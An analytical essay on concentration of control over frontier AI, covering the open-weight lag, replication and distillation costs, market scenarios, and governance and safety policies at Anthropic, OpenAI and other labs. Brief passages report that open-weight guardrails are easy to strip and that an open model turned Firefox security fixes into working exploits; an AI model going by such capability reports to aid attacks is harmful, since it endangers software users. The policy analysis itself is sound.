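Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their leading models, so their place in the table matters to many people besides their customers. The open-weight lag measures how long those people wait for an open model to match the best closed ones.

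Epoch AI's main estimate, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, is that the best open-weight models trailed the record-holder by an average of four months and eight points. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about seven points. For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available each day and found the last date on which the record-holder was not clearly better. It drew random samples from its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model beat the older record-holder in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch AI treated it as having caught up.

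The 5% rule favors open models when scores are close. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model at the end of May 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November, more than six months earlier, but its margin of less than two points could be partly luck. At 14 points a year, the eight-point gap equals almost seven months, which is closer to the stricter rule's estimate.

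Later measurements are in the same range. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put the lag at 4.4 months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. It used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its figures are a poor basis for long-range projections. They show open models doubling their task length every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5, which would close the gap completely in less than a year if those rates continued.

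The most recent figure for the lag is also the shortest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Those lags go back to 1 September and 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. By December Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2, on 9 November according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

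The lag also rises and falls regularly, which an average doesn't show. It drops when a developer publishes a stronger open model, then grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better one. Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months after the first model that performed as well. If no better open model had followed by mid-September, the lag would have been over six months. A lag measured on the day a strong open model comes out can therefore make open models look closer than they usually are.

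### Harder work, longer lags

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well open-weight models can carry out cyberattacks. The best was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It performed like Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on narrow tasks, but only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, then seven months old, on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. AISI's internal tests of earlier open-weight models had found gaps of six to ten months.

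Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%. They would complete a ten-step task 90% and 74% of the time, and a hundred-step task 37% and 5% of the time. The effect is weaker in practice because real models can notice and correct some mistakes, but it could explain why the same model can be four months behind on short exercises and seven months behind on a full attack.

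US government tests also found a gap between open and closed models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release. But it was significantly weaker than the best closed American models, and weaker than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released to the public less than three weeks earlier.

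In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on a version of Epoch AI's index for cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag, about seven months, for a very different ability, following the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. AISI's figures suggest the gap is shrinking, while Epoch AI's general index suggests it is growing slightly, so neither trend is certain.

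Training for particular benchmarks makes open models' general lag look shorter than it is. A developer can collect questions similar to those on a public test and train its model on them, which raises the score but may not make the model better at anything else. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers put more effort into the public ones. If such training added three points to an open model's score, it would hide about two and a half months of lag.

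Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private test questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look weaker than it is. To limit gaming, Artificial Analysis keeps some test material secret and plans to withhold more. On balance, the four-month figure is probably too low for difficult, unfamiliar work, and a range of four to seven months is safer.

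### Do open weights break the concentration?

Open weights are the best argument against the claim that a few people control frontier AI, because a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt such models to their own needs and remove the guardrails. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access.

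The developer also loses control of the price. DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million tokens (chunks of text) for its V4 Flash model, while another company sells access to the same model for $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

People use open models for serious work. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), almost nobody did anything of economic value with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers choose and switch models more freely than most, so its figures exaggerate open models' share of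 the whole market. A year earlier, revenue was also split very differently from use. Closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation finding cited by Tom's Hardware.

However, the strongest open models come from a few companies, which in the summer of 2026 were Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Millions of people can decide what to do with Kimi K3 only because Moonshot's managers decided to publish it. Each new release depends on a similar decision by a small group, and companies sometimes change their minds about publishing models.

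Meta is the clearest case. In July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 129.0 on Epoch AI's index, one point below the best model at the time. When it published Llama 4 in April 2025, its best open model was more than eleven points behind. A year later, Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Anyone who had built on Llama could keep using it, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 and Muse Spark 152.6, a gap equal to well over a year of progress at the frontier.

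Meta closed its newest model in April 2026 but partly reversed course in August, when it published the weights of a different model, Muse Glimmer, as Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). This made Meta's policy more open, but the policy still depends heavily on the company's own choice. The users of Llama had no right to decide either move.

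Other companies release the weights of some models and keep stronger ones closed. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models but sells some of its strongest, such as Qwen3.7-Max, only as a service. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.7. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150.

Running the best open models also takes far more hardware than most people have. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for serving it lists at least 64 AI accelerators. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have it can't run it. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

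Most users therefore rent access from a hosting company, which gives the owners of data centres some control. They have less control than a closed laboratory does, because customers can take the same weights to another host if one refuses to run an open model or limits what they do with it. Publishing weights spreads decisions about how a model is used among hundreds of companies with enough chips, and among many more people for the smaller models, but it doesn't spread decisions about what to train next.

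### What a few months leave to the leaders

Because of the lag, managers at the leading laboratories are the first to decide whether to sell a model with a new capability, offer it to selected customers or keep it for internal work. For some months, nobody outside the leading group has a similar model, so nobody outside it can make a different choice. The published lags start when a model becomes available, so any earlier internal use adds to the head start.

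Leading companies often catch up with one another sooner than open-weight models catch up with them. After GPT-4, companies stayed at the top of the index for a median of twelve weeks, while open-weight models lagged by four to seven months. The managers of one laboratory may therefore have a new capability to themselves only until another leading laboratory matches it, and three companies together may control it for several months more. To withhold it for longer, they would also need the agreement of Moonshot, Z.ai and anyone else able to catch up.

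In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed. In June, the best open-weight model only matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. Defenders could use a lag of a few months to repair software before attackers had an unrestricted model as strong as the April ones.

Open models can catch up before defenders have finished their work. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a short time to study the fix and exploit the flaw. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run GLM-5.3, so Z.ai can no longer control who uses it to make such attacks.

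## Cost estimates: how cheaply a leading model can be copied

A company that doesn't want to depend on the models Z.ai or Moonshot publishes has to train its own. Reaching a new level of capability first is very expensive and has become more so almost every year, but matching that level later costs much less. Running a finished model is a separate expense that grows with the number of users. If matching becomes cheap quickly enough, many more companies will be able to decide for themselves what to train and release.

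### Being first, matching and running

OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, according to figures collected in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). By these figures, the cost roughly tripled each year. Compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective annually, so five times the compute a year later costs about 3.8 times as much.

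If the cost of a leading run had kept tripling after GPT-4, it would have reached $2.7 billion in 2026. That figure is only an extrapolation. Epoch AI has little data on the closed models of the past year and a half, and capabilities have at times improved without much growth in training compute.

The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives research costs as the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable. A company that copies an existing model can skip some of this research. In 2022, two years after GPT-3 came out, Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price. Image recognition got cheaper even faster. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

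Estimates of how fast running costs are falling depend on whether they account for the number of tokens a model uses. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, published one analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates that the price per token for a given level of performance typically fell about 37-fold a year. But newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. When Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this, they found a fall of five- to tenfold a year.

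### How fast matching gets cheaper

An efficiency gain of 3x a year means that training a model to a given standard takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier. This is the most familiar estimate, and it comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The study considered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures, Amodei's guess of about 4x and an estimate of 3x that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the prices of open models. These support the 2024 estimate less than their closeness suggests, because the first is a guess and the second concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

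Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6x. They used capability scores like those in the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from families of models that share a recipe but differ in size. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. To keep C the same, log F must fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, each year. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, about six, a year.

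The weakest part of the estimate is k, which is based on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation alone gives about 4x a year, and the third about 20x. The full range is from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x.

MIRI's estimate is higher because it measures specifically how fast others catch up. For a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach each one by a given date. From 2023 to 2025, that minimum fell by 16x a year at the median score, or by nearly 60x on a weighted average. Followers can advance faster than pioneers because they know a goal is attainable and can train on the output of the model that reached it first.

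Critics of the analysis pointed out that the method is very sensitive to models that reach a score first but use compute wastefully. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach one score, and a Claude model reached it about a week later with far less compute, which made a week's progress look like years' worth. Removing Grok 3 and another suspect model lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many of them think for longer before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to running. The author's best guess is 20x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x. One critic, who thought the method exaggerated progress, still forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year on the same measure.

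A broader review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found error bars from 1.1x to 300x across the published estimates. Its own guess is 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. An old figure of 3x is probably too low for a company only trying to catch up, but the evidence doesn't support a precise replacement.

### A billion-dollar model, one year on

Suppose that a leading training run costs $1 billion today. Chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective each year, the rate used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and the yearly efficiency gain is g. After t years, matching today's model costs:

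cost = $1 billion / (1.3 × g)ᵗ

| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost of matching after one year | When $100 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | $256 million | 20 months |
| 6x | $128 million | 13 months |
| 16x | $48 million | 9 months |
| 60x | $13 million | 6 months |

These dates are when the follower can afford the run. It still has to find out which methods work and carry out the run, which might take three months.

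Meanwhile, if the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, its newest run after 20 months uses 15 times the original compute and costs about $9.8 billion. The follower, still spending $100 million, has matched a model that is 20 months old. It began with a tenth of the leader's compute and now has about a hundredth. A larger efficiency gain would let the follower match the old model sooner, but it wouldn't narrow this gap, because the leader can use the better methods too.

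The follower can stop the gap from growing by raising its own compute fivefold a year. It then stays a fixed time behind:

lag in years = log(10) / log(5 × g)

The predicted lag is ten months if the efficiency gain is 3x, eight months at 6x, just over six at 16x and just under five at 60x. The measured open-weight lag of four to seven months fits the higher, catch-up rates best. This is weak confirmation, because the tenfold gap is a round number and benchmark scores overstate how capable some of the followers are. But the calculation does show how companies with far less compute could trail by a roughly constant few months without ever taking the lead.

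To stay a few months behind the leader, a follower that spends $100 million today would need to spend about $5.7 billion on a single training run three years later. The number of companies that can afford this may shrink, even as falling replication costs let more companies build last year's model.

### Why better methods help both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown gave a general account of this in 2023. How many computing operations a dollar buys depends on the hardware, and how much performance those operations produce depends on the algorithms. When either rate improves, a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

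They trace how an imaginary "Capability X" spreads. At first nobody can afford to train a model that has it. Then training becomes efficient enough for the largest spender to develop it, and for a while no one else can. With further improvements, a medium-sized company can train a model with the same ability, and eventually an individual can too. By then the largest spender has a newer capability that nobody else can match. If Capability X is dangerous, the largest spender is likely to encounter it first, which gives everyone else time to prepare before it spreads.

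Pilz and colleagues expected several things to widen the leaders' advantage:

- Leaders increase their budgets faster than anyone else.
- They keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.
- Some of them design their own chips and get to use them first and at lower cost.

Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In experiments reviewed by Epoch AI, replacing an older type of language model with a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, reduced the compute needed 6.3-fold at a small scale and 26-fold with 30 times as much compute. If this holds at much larger scales, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget benefits less from the leader's methods, even when it knows exactly what they are.

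The record since 2023 supports the main prediction. The companies that set benchmark records all had a great deal of compute, and others matched them within months. Secrecy has slowed imitators less than Pilz and colleagues expected. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories produced reasoning models of their own, sometimes with several times less training compute. Academics with little public information to work from came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

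It is less clear that the leaders are pulling away. Epoch AI finds that the compute gap between American and Chinese models has grown only modestly and the capability gap has stayed roughly constant. It expects little narrowing over the next two or three years, because export controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has suggested that the gap may be widening.

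Money isn't sufficient either, as Meta's benchmark results show.

Followers do catch up in one situation, when a task has a performance ceiling. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, it gains nothing by spending more, and everyone else eventually reaches the same level. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and a better digit reader would be of little use. Much office work may be similar. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate AI work doesn't need the smartest model, and quotes an investor who expects open-source models eventually to handle 95% of businesses' queries. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, also suggested that frontier models are more powerful than everyday work requires.

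The remaining 5% could still matter a lot. Trading firms and hackers compete against opponents, so the best model can be worth much more to them than one that is slightly worse. There is also no apparent limit to how good models can get at AI research or cyberattacks, where decisions about the strongest models have the largest consequences.

### What a cheap DeepSeek run leaves out

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to o1 on some benchmarks, caused technology shares to fall because it seemed to show that leading models could be made for very little money. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. It guesses that o1 took ten times as many, but calls this figure speculative.

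A rough conversion into money shows why the final run looked so cheap. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, R1's training would take about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million, against $56 million for o1. The price and speed are illustrative round numbers, and neither total comes from the companies' accounts.

A sum like this covers only the successful run, leaving out earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries, data and the cost of serving users afterwards. Experiments alone can cost more than the final run, as they do at the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu. DeepSeek pays less than its American competitors, but its junior researchers still earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI had also already shown that reasoning models worked, so DeepSeek did not have to bet on an unproven idea.

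R1 is good evidence that a company can match a leading model cheaply, but poor evidence of what it costs to develop one first. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated. A new company with $6 million and no research staff could not have built it.

### Distillation

A follower can save more by learning directly from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This gives the weaker model worked solutions that it would otherwise have needed a lot of trial and error to find.

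The savings can be large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

DeepSeek's own experiments show what is lost. The company used R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and tested them on competition mathematics (AIME), broader mathematics problems (MATH) and PhD-level science questions (GPQA).

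| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored less than five points below R1 on MATH but more than 22 points below it on the other two tests. Distillation would seem to have copied nearly all of R1's ability if MATH were the only test. Small distilled models also tend to store fewer facts, and developers may have tuned them for particular benchmarks.

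Copying answers probably can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. A follower still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the attempts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it.

Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its interactions with Claude. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In a policy post about keeping America ahead in AI, Anthropic also claimed that Chinese laboratories have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in export controls and "large-scale distillation attacks".

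Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter restrictions on them, so its account needs independent support. The experiments make it plausible that distillation helped a lot. But the investment firm Sequoia Capital, which calls the extraction alleged, argues that distillation doesn't explain all of China's lead in open models. It also credits Chinese laboratories' researchers, substantial compute and strong pre-trained models.

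Some laboratories let competitors learn from their models. Sequoia Capital points out that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, could legally learn from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi when making its Inkling model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of GPT or Claude. A laboratory can also keep its strongest model for itself or for chosen customers, leaving followers only older models to distil. The leaders' release decisions therefore affect how quickly others can catch up.

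### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four ways the AI market could develop. Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla writing in a personal capacity, asks how interchangeable models will become and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Likely suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Many companies, as with medicines whose patents have expired |
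| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | A few very large companies |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general use | Little | Different leaders in different fields |
| Big AI | No | A lot | The largest technology companies and laboratories |

Falling training costs alone would not bring about Generic AI. In the billion-dollar example, costs fall quickly, but the follower never reaches the frontier because the leader's extra spending keeps producing better models. Generic AI requires something like a performance ceiling, so that extra spending stops making much difference to customers. If there is no ceiling and each generation of models requires more capital than the last, the result is Big AI.

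Brent Crude AI is the easiest of the four to misread. Customers could switch freely among suppliers selling nearly identical models, and prices might be low, but only the few companies that could afford to produce those models would decide what to train. In Specialized Frontiers, a hospital group or a manufacturer with unusual data might lead its own field, and decisions about the most capable systems would be spread across industries.

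Gahntz doesn't say which of the four futures is most likely and warns governments against betting on one. Gahntz finds some risk of excessive concentration in all four, and companies that supply chips and compute do well in each. Only the Big AI future would justify the leading laboratories' very high valuations, so investors are in effect betting that copying will not become cheap enough to matter.

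### If AI does the research

All of these estimates assume that people do most of the research. Pilz and colleagues raised the possibility that AI might become good enough to improve chips and algorithms. A laboratory with more compute could then run more and better automated researchers and keep their discoveries to itself. Those discoveries would help it build still better automated researchers, which would discover more.

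Automated research could increase a lead even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and both become 6x more efficient each year. If automated research raises the leader's rate to 12x and the follower can't copy the new methods, the leader's effective advantage doubles each year, from tenfold to eightyfold in three years. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains from such research as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

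The most common reply is that research needs experiments as well as researchers. A million automated scientists sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Some of the largest efficiency gains may also appear only in bigger training runs, so software might not be able to improve indefinitely without more hardware. Epoch AI finds this argument suggestive, but the evidence comes from experiments far smaller than a frontier run, and automated researchers might find ways to learn more from each experiment.

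A shortage of compute for experiments would slow the leader down and make a sudden leap less likely. But whoever has the most chips would still have the advantage, so the shortage would be little help to a follower with a tenth as much compute.

Another reply is that ideas leak. Followers have so far benefited from hiring staff who change employers, working out how new products were made, and distilling released models. These methods would help less if a laboratory used its best model mainly for its own research, released only weaker ones, and employed fewer people who knew how its methods worked.

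If AI systems did most of the work of a major training run, decisions could also become more concentrated inside the laboratory. Today a company's leaders need many engineers to carry out such a run, and any of those engineers can object or leave. With AI systems doing most of the work, the leaders would need far fewer people's cooperation. They could also assign some of the same systems to audit and criticise their plans, but the economics of automation would not force them to.

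## Company documents: who has the right to decide

Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide most of its shareholder votes, although the seven together own less than a quarter of the ordinary shares. But shareholders don't usually vote on whether to train or release a model. Share structures, charters and trusts determine who picks a company's directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. A separate document, the company's safety framework, specifies who approves a model and which tests and safeguards it needs before further training or release.

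### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, describes two individual shares with unusual powers.

Anthropic's seven founders hold its Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

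Each founder also keeps about 3.2% of the ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares carry another 1.6% of all votes, so four founders acting together would have 50.1% + 4 × 1.6%, or 56.5%. The other three would lose even if every outside investor joined them. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC account of the prospectus, reports that the special votes don't depend on the founders' economic stake and that nothing will dilute them. The founders would therefore keep those votes even if they sold shares.

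The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company gives its strategic partners minimal voting rights. If these partners include Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic, their influence comes much more from the chips they supply and their contracts with the company than from their shares.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the other special share, Class T. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026). The founders' votes decide who gets the other three seats.

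Despite the 50.1% figure, Amodei and his fellow founders could therefore win every general shareholder vote and still be unable to keep him in his job if the trust's four directors wanted him out. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the board could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if it expected shareholders to lose heavily, as long as it had properly considered their interests. This is the reading of one writer, who also doubts that the trust will be a meaningful check in practice.

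One reason for that doubt is that the founders helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* also describes an odd side effect of the trust's power. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

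The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Frazier did not recall seeing any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI has a more direct chain of command. Since October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. Such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI's business, but a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director.

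The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The Anthropic trust lacks this power. Because the memorandum is an agreement with a state official, it should be harder for OpenAI to drop than a rule the company wrote for itself.

The committee may be less independent than this suggests, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

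The committee's explicit veto applies to release. A laboratory can use a model extensively before releasing it, as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and a committee that can only stop a release has no comparable power over that use.

### Companies that answer to a founder

Meta, Google, SpaceX and DeepSeek have no trust or foundation of this kind above them, so their founders' control is simpler. Companies commonly secure this control with shares that carry extra votes. For example, suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns ten, which carry ten votes each, and the other 90 carry one vote each. She then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%.

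Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds super-voting shares in the company (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*). The directors who could dismiss him therefore depend on his votes for their seats.

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes between them through a class of shares with ten votes each. Neither is Alphabet's chief executive or runs DeepMind, but if they vote together they can choose the board that oversees Alphabet's management. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, works under that management, so the two founders could replace both him and the executives above him.

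Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, xAI's parent company. SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic plans to share power among seven founders, according to The Straits Times. In China, DeepSeek is controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. He also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek's early work, so DeepSeek had few outside investors who could have objected to giving R1 away when it came out in January 2025.

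Very few people can choose the directors at these companies. At Anthropic, three trustees are enough if its trust decides by simple majority. Two people are enough at Alphabet, and one is enough at each of Meta, SpaceX and DeepSeek. That makes eight people for five laboratories, not counting OpenAI's foundation board. The count is rough, and choosing directors is quite different from choosing what to train. Still, the total is well below the hundred people there would be if ten firms had ten decision-makers each.

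### Who approves a model at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under it, staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the dangers of the company's models and the safeguards against them. Colleagues criticise the draft before it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. After deciding, they send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.

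The officer also approves relevant decisions about individual models, since a Risk Report does not accompany every release. In October 2024 this job passed from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Both are among the seven founders. At that time, the CEO and the officer, two of the people who now share the Class F vote, also had the final word on safety assessments, and the officer reported to the CEO. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them.

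A Risk Report needs explicit approval from both the board and the trust only if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that going ahead adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risks. The requirement is a real veto, and it covers the excuse that a company in a race is most likely to use. However, the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer make that judgment, they can avoid the veto by basing their case on something else.

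Internal deployment involves fewer people. When Anthropic determines that a model in internal use may pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its next Risk Report must also discuss whether any internal deployments since the previous report still seem reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review that takes place before internal deployment, but the ordinary procedure doesn't require the board or the trust to agree before the company deploys a model internally.

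Anthropic recognises that its own leaders could be a danger. It recommends that, once AI can replace a whole research staff, every frontier developer have controls strong enough to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from misusing models. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following such industry-wide recommendations on its own.

The approvers also propose amendments to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The trust has no veto. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside checks. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the right to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, list of versions).

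### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to pause.

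The company gave its reasons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026):

- Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high. Slower laboratory trials ended after more powerful models had already arrived.
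- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself. The research organisation RAND judged that its highest standard for protecting weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

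Two narrower commitments to delay replaced the pledge. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that can do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay to catch up on safety if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe. Neither commitment applies if several competitors are close behind and only some are careful. Clear evidence that no competitor is close will be hard to find, because the leader on Epoch AI's index changes so often.

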